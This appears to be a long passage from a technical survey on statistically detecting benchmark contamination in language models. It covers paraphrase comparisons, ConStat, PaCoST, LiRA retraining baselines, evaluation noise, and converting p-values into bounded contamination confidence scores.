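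Results can also depend on which model rewrites the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy across six models fell by 5.1 points, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9. With only 100 questions, one model's gap has a standard error of nearly 5 points if its answers change as often as in the running example, so this rise could be due to chance. It could also mean that GPT-4o answers more accurately when questions are in its own wording. Reddy M and Karmakar take the falls as evidence that models rely on familiar wording, but they don't measure how much harder the paraphrases are.

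### Rewriting questions that nobody has published

The most direct way to measure the added difficulty is to rewrite questions that the model cannot have seen. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, split the gap on a benchmark into two parts:

gap = effect of exposure + ordinary gap from rewriting.

They estimate the ordinary gap by writing new questions, rewriting them under the same rules and testing the same model on both versions. Their final interval allows for error in both gaps and for a further difference of up to 2 points between the new questions and the benchmark.

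Even models that have not seen the questions before can score much higher on the originals than on rewrites. When Opoku and Banahene scored science questions by the answer letter that each model generated, two of five models scored 8.8 points higher on the first version of the unpublished questions than on the rewrites. Both intervals excluded zero, but they are rough because there were only 40 questions. The same models showed no such advantage when scored by the probabilities of the answer options, so the gap also depends on the scoring method. Opoku and Banahene also describe a 2026 study by Xiao and Cheng in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A tester who assumed that the paraphrases were as easy as the originals would flag almost every model for memorisation.

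Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on 200 mathematics and 200 science questions from the published benchmarks. The ten gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

Correcting for difficulty greatly reduces statistical power. In simulations with 200 benchmark questions, the uncorrected interval detected a planted 10-point advantage in at least 96% of audits. After the correction, which relied on only 60 mathematics or 40 science controls, detection fell to 5% for mathematics and 11% for science. The same would happen in the running example. Suppose the tester adds 200 unpublished pairs on which the model's answers differ as often, and finds a gap of exactly zero. The uncertainty in that estimate would raise the p-value from 0.013 to about 0.11, or to about 0.05 with 500 unpublished pairs.

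### Predicting a score from other models

Another way to estimate the difference in difficulty is to see how other models' scores change between the two sets. Anand's comparison of completions across model families rests on a similar idea. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned it into a test of whole benchmarks:

1. Choose a set of reference models and a reference benchmark, and score every model on both the original and the reference benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models and added a random guesser.
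2. Sort the reference models' scores on each benchmark separately, and pair the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. Fit a smooth curve H through these pairs, so that H(s) is the original-benchmark score to expect from a model that scores s on the reference benchmark.
3. Calculate the target model's excess, δ = (score on the original) − H(score on the reference).
4. Resample both the questions and the reference models many times, and recalculate δ each time. The spread of these values gives a lower bound on the excess and a p-value for the null hypothesis that the excess is at most zero.

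In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original. It scores 72%, so the excess is 35 points. In the running example, if reference models that score 69% on the rewrites typically score 73% on the originals, then a difference in difficulty accounts for 4 of the 5 points and the excess is 1 point.

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by its result, a score inflated relative to other models, rather than by what was in the training data. In their simulations of clean models, directly comparing scores on the original and rewritten questions gave far too many small p-values when the originals were easier. The p-values from their test, ConStat, stayed close to uniformly distributed, as they should for clean models.

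#### Rewordings or new questions

The reference benchmark can be a set of reworded questions, a set of new questions in the same style, or another benchmark for the same skill. Reworded questions are the easiest to match in difficulty, but a model that has memorised a question may also do better on its reworded version, which would hide part of the inflation in the original score.

A test based on rewordings can miss most of the gain from contamination. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 mathematics questions each. Compared with questions left out of this training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the trained wording and by 19 points on rewordings not used in training. A test based on rewordings would detect only the 6-point difference. They estimate that 76% of the gain carried over to the rewordings, with an interval from 50% to 113%. If 76% also carried over in the running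 example, and contamination caused the whole 5-point gap, the full gain would be about 21 points.

Developers can also train on rewordings. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that this could raise a model's scores to GPT-4's level on three benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on reworded GSM8K questions and measured about 50 points of inflation on those questions. ConStat detected no excess when the reference questions were other rewordings (p = 0.99), but estimated an excess of 56 points when GPT-4 Turbo wrote new reference questions.

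With new questions, ConStat detected 60 of the 61 deliberately trained models, and its estimates of the inflation closely followed the true values. With rewordings, it detected 41 of the 46 models trained on the original wording.

They then tested each reference model against the others. The tests flagged no models when they used reworded questions, but new questions gave five significant results after correction for multiple tests, with excesses between 3 and 8 points. One was for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where the developer had reported contamination. The other four were for Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B.

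#### When the other models are a poor guide

ConStat assumes that switching between benchmarks affects the target model's score in the same way as the scores of reference models that perform similarly. A change of format can break this assumption. Microsoft's Phi-2 had an excess of 39 points on GSM8K, with a p-value below 0.0001, when the reference benchmark was MathQA. In this test, models could write out their working on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA in a single token. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the excess to this difference, since Phi-2 is a small model trained to reason in steps.

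Their full results suggest a similar problem with the new questions. On three benchmarks, Phi-2 and Phi-3-mini scored 5 to 8 points lower on the originals than the curve predicted. The one-sided p-values were between 0.987 and 1, so these shortfalls are as hard to attribute to chance as many of the positive findings. Training on the benchmark can't explain a shortfall. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text written by other language models, so questions by GPT-4 Turbo may suit them unusually well. Alternatively, many of the reference models may have inflated scores on the originals. Under either explanation, something other than the target's own contamination moved the result by as much as the 3 to 8 point excesses that Dekoninck and colleagues interpret as contamination.

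Contaminated reference models raise the curve and so hide inflation in the target. Dekoninck and colleagues removed Mistral 7B for this reason but kept the two suspect Llama models, accepting a more cautious test. Choosing reference models has since become harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four public base models (models without later training to follow instructions) keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80% of GSM8K's test questions with answers, although none of them was in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 0.8%.

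### Comparing confidence instead of accuracy

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, compare how confident a model is in its answers to original and rewritten questions, on the theory that training on a question raises confidence even when the answer stays the same. The test has three steps:

1. Have a language model, in their case Llama 2 7B, reword each question.
2. Let the model under test answer both versions, then ask it whether each answer is correct. The probability it gives to "Yes" is its confidence.
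3. Subtract the confidence on the rewrite from the confidence on the original, and run a one-sided paired t-test. With an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s over n questions, t = d̄/(s/√n). The test flags the benchmark if p is below 0.05.

Zhang, Lin and Wan checked the test on a dataset released after Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They trained both models on some of its questions, and the test flagged those questions with p-values of 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. It did not flag the questions they left out, and it did not flag either model before this training.

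They then tested ten open models on six benchmarks, using 400 questions from each. Nine of the ten models had at least two p-values below 0.05, and the researchers conclude that almost all the models and benchmarks are suspect. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, where chance would produce about three, and seven remained significant after a strict correction for 60 tests. Luck can't explain this pattern, but a slightly inaccurate baseline could, because with 400 questions an average difference of only 0.08 standard deviations is enough to reach p = 0.05.

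The evidence on whether the baseline is right comes from two models and one dataset, and part of it suggests the baseline is wrong. Zhang, Lin and Wan repeated the test on the original Llama 2 with five random seeds and two sets of questions it had not trained on. If the model were equally confident on the original and rewritten questions on average, the ten p-values should have been scattered between 0 and 1. All ten were between 0.73 and 0.99, which means that the model was consistently more confident on the rewrites. In this case the error makes a false alarm less likely, but it shows that a clean model's average difference need not be zero. With another model or benchmark, the error could make false alarms more likely. Two annotators also rejected about 10% of a sample of rewrites because they changed the meaning or left the wording the same.

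Opoku and Banahene ran a similar test on their own rewrites, using the probability of the model's answer as its confidence. The test flagged one of ten combinations of model and benchmark, Phi-3-mini on science questions (p = 0.017), but this result was not significant after correction for ten tests. Phi-3-mini's accuracy was almost identical on the original and rewritten questions, so even if the difference in confidence was real, it had not inflated the score. The study shows that such tests need not flag nearly everything, but it does not refute the PaCoST finding, because the models, rewrites and measure of confidence were all different.

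Some of the 24 flags probably reflect contamination, since these benchmarks had been public for years. It is unclear how many, because the study had no unpublished benchmark on which to run the same ten models with the same rewriter. The 24 flags would be strong evidence of contamination if the test flagged about 5% of combinations on such a benchmark, but no evidence if it flagged 40%.

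## Which variation between runs belongs in the baseline

In a contamination test, the gap between a model's scores on original and rewritten questions usually changes when the tester samples new answers, picks different questions or writes new rewrites. It would also change if the developer retrained the model. The tester has to decide which of these sources of variation the null baseline should include. Omitting a source that matters makes the baseline too narrow and the p-value too small, while including one that the null hypothesis holds fixed usually makes the baseline too wide and reduces the test's power.

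### Four sources of variation

A language model's answers vary between runs because it normally picks each token at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. Results also depend on the test items, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its creators could have written. They depend on the rewrites or controls too, since another rewriter or another week of news articles would give a slightly different comparison. Retraining the model on the same data would also produce a slightly different model.

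| Null hypothesis | Variation its baseline must contain | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Retraining without the item, and sampling if the score uses sampled answers | The item |
| Matched-control | The choice of items and controls, and any sampling | The model |
| Exchangeability | The random draw of orders, labels or identifiers, and any sampling | The model and the items |
| No-gap | The choice of questions and rewrites, and any sampling | The model |

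Sampling appears in every row because the score depends on it. With controls or shuffles, the tester can include it without any calculation by scoring them exactly as the items are scored, with the same temperature and number of attempts.

Retraining belongs only in the baseline for the removal null, because the other three hold the model fixed.

### Three runs on 500 questions

Suppose a tester gives a model 500 questions in their original and rewritten forms, and repeats the whole test three times. Each question in each run gets a difference d of 1, −1 or 0, as in the paired bootstrap. The observed gap is the average of all 1,500 values of d. For N questions and R runs, its variance is

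Var(gap) = (σ_item² + σ_run² / R) / N.

The item spread, σ_item, is the standard deviation across questions of each question's average d over endless reruns. The run spread, σ_run, is how far a question's d in a single run typically is from that average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives an equivalent formula for the difference between two models that answer the same questions.

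If the item spread is 0.45, the run spread is 0.30 and the observed gap is 0.03 (3 points), the variance is (0.2025 + 0.09/3)/500 = 0.000465 and the standard error is about 0.0216. The gap is 1.39 standard errors above zero, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. Two shortcuts give much smaller p-values from the same data.

| Calculation | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
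| Both spreads, with 500 questions | 0.0216 | 0.08 |
| All 1,500 results treated as independent | 0.0140 | 0.016 |
| Only the spread between the three runs | 0.0077 | 0.00005 |

Three runs on each of 500 questions give 1,500 results but only 500 independent draws from the spread between items, because repeated runs on one question mostly give the same information about it. Treating all 1,500 results as independent divides both variances by 1,500, which would be right if the model had answered 1,500 different questions once each.

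The last row uses only the differences between the three run averages. Every run contains the same questions and rewrites, so these differences cannot show how much the result depends on which questions and rewrites were chosen. The calculation tests the null hypothesis that the model's long-run accuracy is identical on these exact 500 originals and 500 rewrites. That null is almost certainly false for any model, contaminated or not, because two wordings are rarely equally hard. With enough runs, the tester would detect a difference in one direction or the other. Even a tester interested only in these 500 questions has to allow for luck in the rewriting. When each question has one rewrite, the item spread includes that luck.

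(The figure of 0.00005 also assumes that the tester knows the run spread. A t-test on three run averages has only two degrees of freedom, and would give about 0.03 if the averages varied by exactly the expected amount. That is still too small.)

The tester can calculate the correct standard error without estimating the two spreads separately, by averaging the three values of d for each question, taking the standard deviation of the 500 averages and dividing it by √500. In the example, that standard deviation is √(0.2025 + 0.03), or 0.482, so the standard error is again 0.0216. A bootstrap over questions also works if it keeps each question's runs together.

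More runs would barely help here. Ten runs would lower the p-value to 0.072, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 0.068. If the spreads were swapped, with 0.30 between items and 0.45 between runs, three runs would give a p-value of about 0.046 and ten would give 0.022.

Some changes affect all the questions at once, and the formula leaves them out. A new prompt might raise or lower the gap, and adding more questions or runs would not average this out. If changes of prompt shift the gap with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error in the example rises to √(0.000465 + 0.0004), or about 0.029, and the p-value rises to 0.15. Three runs with the same prompt can't measure this variation, so the tester has to try several prompts.

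### Scores that come out the same every time

A model assigns the same probability to a fixed text on every run, apart from tiny numerical differences. If it always picks the most probable token, its answers should in principle also be the same, though *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that outputs still vary under settings meant to prevent this. A deterministic score does not vary across seeds (the numbers that start a random process), so a tester who calculated the standard error from this variation alone would get zero and would treat a lead of one question as conclusive.

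Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would not change either score, but using another 100 questions of the same kind would typically change a model's score by about five, so the lead of two is no evidence that one model is better. Zero spread across seeds shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not whether an uncontaminated model would have scored the same.

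A test can give the same result on every run and still be inaccurate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of membership tests in which repeated runs tended to flag different items. The only consistent test was a deterministic one that flags items with a low loss. But when Carlini and colleagues tried this test on an image classifier, it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Half of all the images were members, but among the 1% with the lowest loss, where the test was most confident, only 48% were.

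Lowering the temperature to remove variation between runs doesn't strengthen the evidence. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At the normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12, and sampling adds another 1/6, which repeated runs can average away. At temperature zero, the model always succeeds on questions where its chance was above one half and always fails on the rest. This removes the sampling variance but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, so a single run is as noisy as before and repeating it no longer helps.

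### How noisy evaluations are

Repeated runs of ordinary benchmarks give some idea of how large these spreads are. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

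Zhou and colleagues also calculated the effect of treating all 495 results for a model and prompt as independent. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the model's performance on these 99 problems alone. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

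Run-to-run variation can be small even on a short benchmark. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, reports results for ten models, each run five times on 28 tasks. The standard deviation of a model's average score across runs had a mean of 1.3 points and a maximum of 2.8, and in 82.5% of model-task pairs the outcome was the same in all five runs. The choice of tasks could matter far more, because an average score of 70% on 28 tasks has a standard error of up to 8.7 points.

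Repeated runs of the same test can differ widely. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for AI agents, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A language model judges the results and draws up new marking criteria each time, so the standard deviation reflects variation in both the agent and the judge. If chance affected each task independently, the standard deviation would be at most about 4.7 points. Something may therefore have shifted whole runs up or down, although 23 runs are too few to be sure. A tester who uses a language model to mark answers should include repeated marking in the baseline.

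Wang finds that sampling usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but Wang measured differences between pairs of models on the same questions, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. On MATH-500, for example, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half that from sampling. The balance also depends on temperature. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, whereas Wang found that sampling tends to dominate between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the noise came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from sampling at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

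A contamination gap is also a paired difference, so Wang's result may be the better guide to whether repetition will help. However, a contamination gap compares one model on two wordings, while Wang's pairs compare two models on one wording. A tester can find out whether repetition helps by running a small pilot, for which Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs.

The pilot should estimate the spread between runs from results on individual questions, not from the run averages. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions that a model answers correctly half the time, and the estimate based on run averages had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions. In the three-run example, the true standard deviation of the run averages is 1.3 points, but an estimate from just three averages could easily be as low as 0.2 or as high as 2.6.

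All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent draws. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages, and a model that does well on one question in a group will often do well on the others. When Miller allowed for these groups in results from Anthropic models, the standard error rose by 10% on RACE-H and tripled on DROP, both reading tests, and it rose by a factor of 1.9 on MGSM, a set of mathematics questions in many languages. Multiplying the standard error by 1.9 in the three-run example would raise the p-value from 0.08 to 0.23. Contamination tests have the same problem when they use several passages from one book or several rewrites of one question.

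### Training the model again

For the removal null, the important variation is between models. Carlini and colleagues measured it by retraining, in a method they called the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA:

1. Train many models of the same kind as the one under test, each on a random half of a pool of data, so that every item is in the training data of half the models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models for most of their experiments.
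2. Measure each model's confidence p in the item's correct label, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the item, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Find the height of both curves at the value for the model under test. The score is the likelihood ratio, the height of the "with" curve divided by the height of the "without" curve.

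Suppose models trained without an item average 2.0, models trained with it average 3.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the model under test has a value of 4.0, the likelihood ratio is about 6.5. On an easier item, the two groups might average 5.0 and 5.5, and the model under test might have a value of 5.2. A test with one threshold for all items would rate the easier item as more likely to be memorised, because 5.2 is higher than 4.0. But the likelihood ratio for the easier item is only about 1, because models that never saw it score about as high.

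A version of LiRA that needs less compute trains only the models without the item and calculates how often they would reach a value at least as high as the one observed. For the harder item, this gives a p-value of about 0.023. The baseline is slightly broader than the one in Zhang and colleagues' two-world argument, because the retrained models differ in the rest of their data as well as in the randomness of training.

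LiRA's improvement over the loss test is easy to miss in average accuracy. On the image classifier, LiRA was right 63.8% of the time and the loss test 59.4%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members and the loss test found none. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results at low false-positive rates like this one.

#### Decisions that depend on the seed

Hayes and colleagues applied LiRA to language models with up to a billion parameters and training sets of up to about 50 million texts. Detection didn't improve steadily with model size. When they matched training data to model size, the AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Retraining more models would probably not have helped much, since the last doubling in their number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

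A retitled version of their paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), also examines how much the verdict on a single text depends on randomness in training. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the seed that set the order of the texts. They then ran LiRA on each of the 127 models, using the same set of retrained models as the baseline each time.

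The overall result was very stable, with an AUC of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. The verdicts on individual texts were not. At a false-positive rate of 2%, LiRA's verdicts on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, which means that it flagged each of these texts in roughly 41% to 59% of the models. Only about 0.03% of non-members had verdicts this unstable. One likely reason is that models forget texts they saw early in training, and the seed decides which texts come early. (This model had far less training data than usual for its size, which makes members easier to detect.)

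Hayes and colleagues conclude that when LiRA correctly flags a text that it flags in only about half of the models trained on it, the flag reflects chance variation between seeds and not reliable knowledge about membership. That seems too strong. The 50% rate describes the test's power for that text, and the strength of a flag also depends on how often the test would flag the text in models trained without it. If that happens 2% of the time, a flag is 25 times as likely for a member as for a non-member, which is substantial evidence. But the 2% is an average over non-members, and this experiment doesn't give the rate for any one text. It does show that the absence of a flag is only weak evidence of non-membership, and that the texts flagged in one model are a poor guide to which texts another training run would memorise.

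Thresholds also vary from one trained model to the next. Jebreel and colleagues set LiRA's threshold using only the retrained models, as an outsider would have to. On image classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting, a threshold meant to allow a false-positive rate of 0.001% allowed 0.033% on average. The standard deviation across models was 0.466%, so a few models with very high rates probably account for most of the excess. These were small image models, so the error may differ in size for language models. But the result shows that even a tester who can retrain models should check the threshold on retrained models not used to set it.

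### When variation is the score

Some detectors use the variation itself as the sign of contamination. *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model trained on reworded versions of a test question. It samples several answers to the question. For each answer, it adds up the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens and divides the total by the answer's length. The score is the variance of this quantity across the answers, and a high variance suggests contamination.

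The theory is that a contaminated model sometimes recalls a memorised solution and sometimes works without one, and that switching between the two adds variance. If a share π of the answers come from memory, and the two kinds of answer have averages μ_M and μ_U, the added variance is π(1 − π)(μ_M − μ_U)². This is largest when half the answers come from memory, and zero when all of them do. A thoroughly memorised question could therefore look uncontaminated, whereas other detectors treat very similar answers as a sign of memorisation. Liang and colleagues tested their method on models they had trained on reworded questions, and on one benchmark its AUC was up to 0.22 higher than the best competing method's.

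The variance needs its own null baseline, such as its distribution over matched questions that the model has never seen, with the same temperature and number of answers. Estimates of the variance are also noisy. If a tester samples ten answers per question and the values follow a bell curve, the estimates for two unseen questions with the same true variance will differ by a factor of two or more about a third of the time.

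## Converting a p-value into a contamination confidence score

A p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance of contamination. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector, the Zero-CoT Probe, and converts its p-values into a score that the paper does interpret as a probability. This score, called contamination confidence, runs from 0.5 (no evidence of contamination) to 1 (certainty).

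### Answers without working

CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lan and colleagues argue that this reasoning hides memorisation, because a capable model can work out the answer to a rewritten question almost as reliably as it recalls the answer to a memorised one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, had trained on the GSM8K training questions. With CoT, it solved 95.8% of a sample of them and 96.2% of the rewritten versions.

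The probe therefore makes the model answer immediately. A model that has stored a link between a question and its answer can still use it, but it has to work out the answer to a new question without writing any steps. The tester can skip the reasoning in open models by controlling the output directly, but has to ask commercial models for a bare answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave one on at least 92.8% of questions in every set that Lan and colleagues checked.

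A language model writes the reference questions, with instructions to change the wording, setting and numbers but keep the method of solution, the difficulty and the rough size of the answer. In one example, the original question has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so the average book has 160 pages. The reference question has five notebooks in a 15-inch stack, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. Other language models then check the new solution and answer. Since the answer has changed, memorising the old one doesn't help. This avoids much of the problem Dekoninck and colleagues had with rewordings, where the benefit of memorisation carried over to the reference questions.

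Lan and colleagues take the near-equal results with written working as proof that the two sets are equally hard. This is a weak check, because one set could still be harder to solve without written working, even if a model solves 96% of both sets with it. Better evidence comes from GSM1K, a benchmark published after the training cutoffs of the two models they tested on it. They rewrote its questions in the same way, and the scores stayed near 0.5.

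The probe compares the original and reference questions on four metrics:

- **Accuracy** is the share of immediate answers that are correct.
- **Consistency** is the share of immediate answers that match the model's own answer after full reasoning, so the tester doesn't need an answer key.
- **First-token probability** is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer.
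- **All-token probability** takes every token of the answer into account.

The probe tests the null hypothesis that there is no gap. The one-sided p-value comes from McNemar's test for accuracy and consistency, and from a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples for the two probabilities.

### Results on contaminated models

Lan and colleagues first tested two models on training questions that the developers had confirmed using. They also wanted to know whether the probe could detect a developer who trains on paraphrases to avoid being caught. Retraining the models on paraphrases would have been expensive, so they instead tested the existing models on paraphrases of their training questions, with the numbers unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of answers given without working, with contamination confidence in brackets.

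| Model and training questions | Reference | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math on GSM8K | 22.2% | 29.8% (0.989) | 27.6% (0.951) |
| DeepSeek-Math on MATH | 20.7% | 37.1% (1.000) | 30.0% (1.000) |
| Qwen-Math on GSM8K | 33.4% | 45.8% (1.000) | 42.0% (0.996) |
| Qwen-Math on MATH | 35.3% | 53.1% (1.000) | 47.1% (1.000) |

The lowest of the 32 scores across all four metrics was 0.920. Two OLMo models that had trained on the MATH questions also scored highly. OLMo 2's scores ranged from 0.879 to at least 0.995, and OLMo 3's were at least 0.977.

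A more realistic experiment used two models, each trained on six paraphrases of every question in half of a dataset. Qwen-Math was trained on olympiad problems, and Qwen3-8B on questions about science, business and finance. The probe was then run on the original wording. On the half used in training, both models' accuracy without working was about 9 points higher on the originals than on the references, and all eight confidence scores were at least 0.997. On the other half, no score was above 0.64.

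They also tried to defeat the probe by training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of paraphrases and versions with new numbers. The four scores still ranged from 0.862 to above 0.998. Among commercial models, GPT-4o scored 0.855 for accuracy and 0.790 for consistency on the GSM8K test questions, and 0.984 and 0.989 on MATH-500.

These are good results for a detector that can work from answers alone.

### The largest Bayes factor

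To convert a p-value into a probability of contamination, a tester needs a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model is contaminated than if it is clean. The Bayes factor depends on how p-values are distributed in each case. For a clean model, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. Small p-values should be more common for contaminated models, but the tester doesn't know by how much.

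*Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) deals with this by considering a whole family of densities:

f(p) = ξ p^(ξ − 1), with 0 < ξ ≤ 1.

When ξ is 1, f(p) is the same flat density as for clean models. Smaller values of ξ concentrate the density nearer zero. Since the density for clean models is 1, f(p) is also the Bayes factor in favour of contamination. At p = 0.01, the Bayes factor is 5.0 if ξ is 0.5, 8.0 if ξ is 0.22, and 6.3 if ξ is 0.1.

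The maximum is at ξ = 1/ln(1/p). Substituting this into f(p) gives the largest Bayes factor in the family:

BF = 1 / (−e p ln p), for p below 1/e (about 0.37).

For a larger p-value, the best available choice is ξ = 1, so the Bayes factor is 1. Lan and colleagues then assume that contamination was as likely as not before the test, which gives

contamination confidence = BF / (BF + 1).

The last column of the next table shows the result of the same calculation if only 10% of models were contaminated to begin with.

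| p-value | Largest Bayes factor | Contamination confidence | With a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 53 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 399 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

With 10,000 resamples, the smallest nonzero p-value the bootstrap can produce is 0.0001. When the p-value is zero, Lan and colleagues write the score as ">0.998".

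The bound holds for many densities outside this family. Sellke and colleagues prove it for any alternative under which the p-values below a cutoff are at least as concentrated towards zero when the cutoff is lower. For example, the share of p-values below 0.01 among those below 0.02 must be at least as large as the share below 0.1 among those below 0.2. They also checked the bound against two-sided tests on normally distributed data, allowing any distribution of effects that is symmetric with a single peak at zero. The largest Bayes factor was 2.4 at p = 0.05 and 8.2 at p = 0.01, so the formula is approximately right for these tests too, though at p = 0.01 it is slightly too low to be a strict bound.

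### A ceiling, not a probability

Lan and colleagues correctly describe the Bayes factor as an upper bound, but they interpret the resulting score as the probability of contamination. The formula sets ξ from the observed p-value, always to the value that most favours contamination, so the score is the highest probability of contamination under any alternative in the family.

A simulation by Sellke and colleagues shows how far a typical probability can be below this ceiling. It covers tests of a long series of drugs, half of which have a negligible effect. Among the drugs with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% have a negligible effect, and typically close to 50% do. Among those with a p-value close to 0.01, the share is at least 7% and typically about 15%. If contamination tests behave the same way, about half of the models with a p-value near 0.05, which score 0.71, are contaminated,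 as are about 85% of those with a p-value near 0.01, which score 0.89.

*On the Interpretation of P-Values* (Sellke, 2017) suggests three-quarters of the bound as a rough estimate of the Bayes factor. Sellke found this reasonable for p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, provided that the tests are sensitive enough for a typical real effect to give a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. With this adjustment, p = 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of 6 and a probability of 0.86, and p = 0.05 gives a probability of 0.65.

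The bound can also be too low. In the earlier example of 500 pairs of questions, with a gap of 5 points and a p-value of 0.013, the formula gives a Bayes factor of 6.5 and a score of 0.87. But if the tester had predicted a gap of exactly 5 points in advance, the Bayes factor against a gap of zero would be about 15. The bound does not cover alternative hypotheses this precise, and few testers could justify one.

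In practice, the p-values may not be valid. Sellke and colleagues assume that p-values are uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, and they had in mind precise hypotheses, such as a gap of zero. The probe's null hypothesis also includes every gap below zero. If clean models usually do better on the reference questions, small p-values will be rarer than the formula assumes, and the score will understate the evidence for contamination. Reference questions that are harder than the originals make small p-values more common, so the score overstates the evidence. In the earlier example with rewrites that were 2 points harder, a test on 5,000 pairs gave a clean model a p-value below 0.05, and therefore a contamination confidence above 0.71, about 90% of the time.

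The prior matters as much as the Bayes factor. Lan and colleagues chose 50% to avoid introducing subjective bias, but 50% is also an assumption. If 10% of models are contaminated, a p-value of 0.01 gives a contamination probability of at most 0.47. For a benchmark that has been on the web for years, a tester might reasonably start at 80%, and the maximum for the same p-value would be 0.97. Reporting the Bayes factor lets readers apply their own prior.

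Testers could avoid the bound if they had enough models whose training data is known. They would run the same test on each model and count how often it gives a p-value close to the observed one, separately for contaminated and clean models. The ratio of the two frequencies estimates the actual Bayes factor. Sellke describes the same approach for a field of science and warns that publication bias makes it difficult. Contamination researchers are better placed because they can train their own models, although these may differ from commercial ones.

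### Scores that never fall below 0.5

The family of alternatives includes ξ = 1, under which contamination has no effect on the p-value. The largest Bayes factor therefore can't be less than 1, and the score can't be less than 0.5, however strong the evidence against contamination. For example, DeepSeek-Math answered 16.0% of the original GSM1K questions and 21.5% of the reference questions correctly, and its score was 0.500.

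This floor biases averages upwards. If p-values for clean models are uniform, about 63% of clean results score exactly 0.5 and the rest score higher, so the average is about 0.53. The bias can be much larger for particular sets of results. Suppose a model has a p-value of 0.01 on one benchmark and 0.99 on another of the same size. A test on the pooled data would give a p-value of about 0.5, because the two results cancel out, but the scores are 0.89 and 0.50, which average 0.69.

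### Combining several benchmarks

A tester with results from several benchmarks might multiply the Bayes factors together. This is valid for independent tests if each Bayes factor uses an alternative chosen in advance, but it is not valid for upper bounds on the Bayes factors. Every bound is at least 1, so adding a benchmark can never lower the product.

*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) sets out which numbers a tester can combine. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. You can think of it as the payout on a bet of 1 unit against the null. If the null is true, the bettor does not expect to make money, and the chance of a payout of at least 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A large payout is therefore evidence against the null.

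The largest Bayes factor is not an e-value, because its average under the null is infinite. For a uniform p-value, the part of the average that comes from p-values below 1/e is

∫ dp / (e p ln(1/p)), from p = 0 to 1/e.

Substituting y = ln(1/p) turns this into (1/e) ∫ dy/y from 1 to infinity, which diverges. Very small p-values are rare, but the bound grows so quickly as p approaches zero that they dominate the average.

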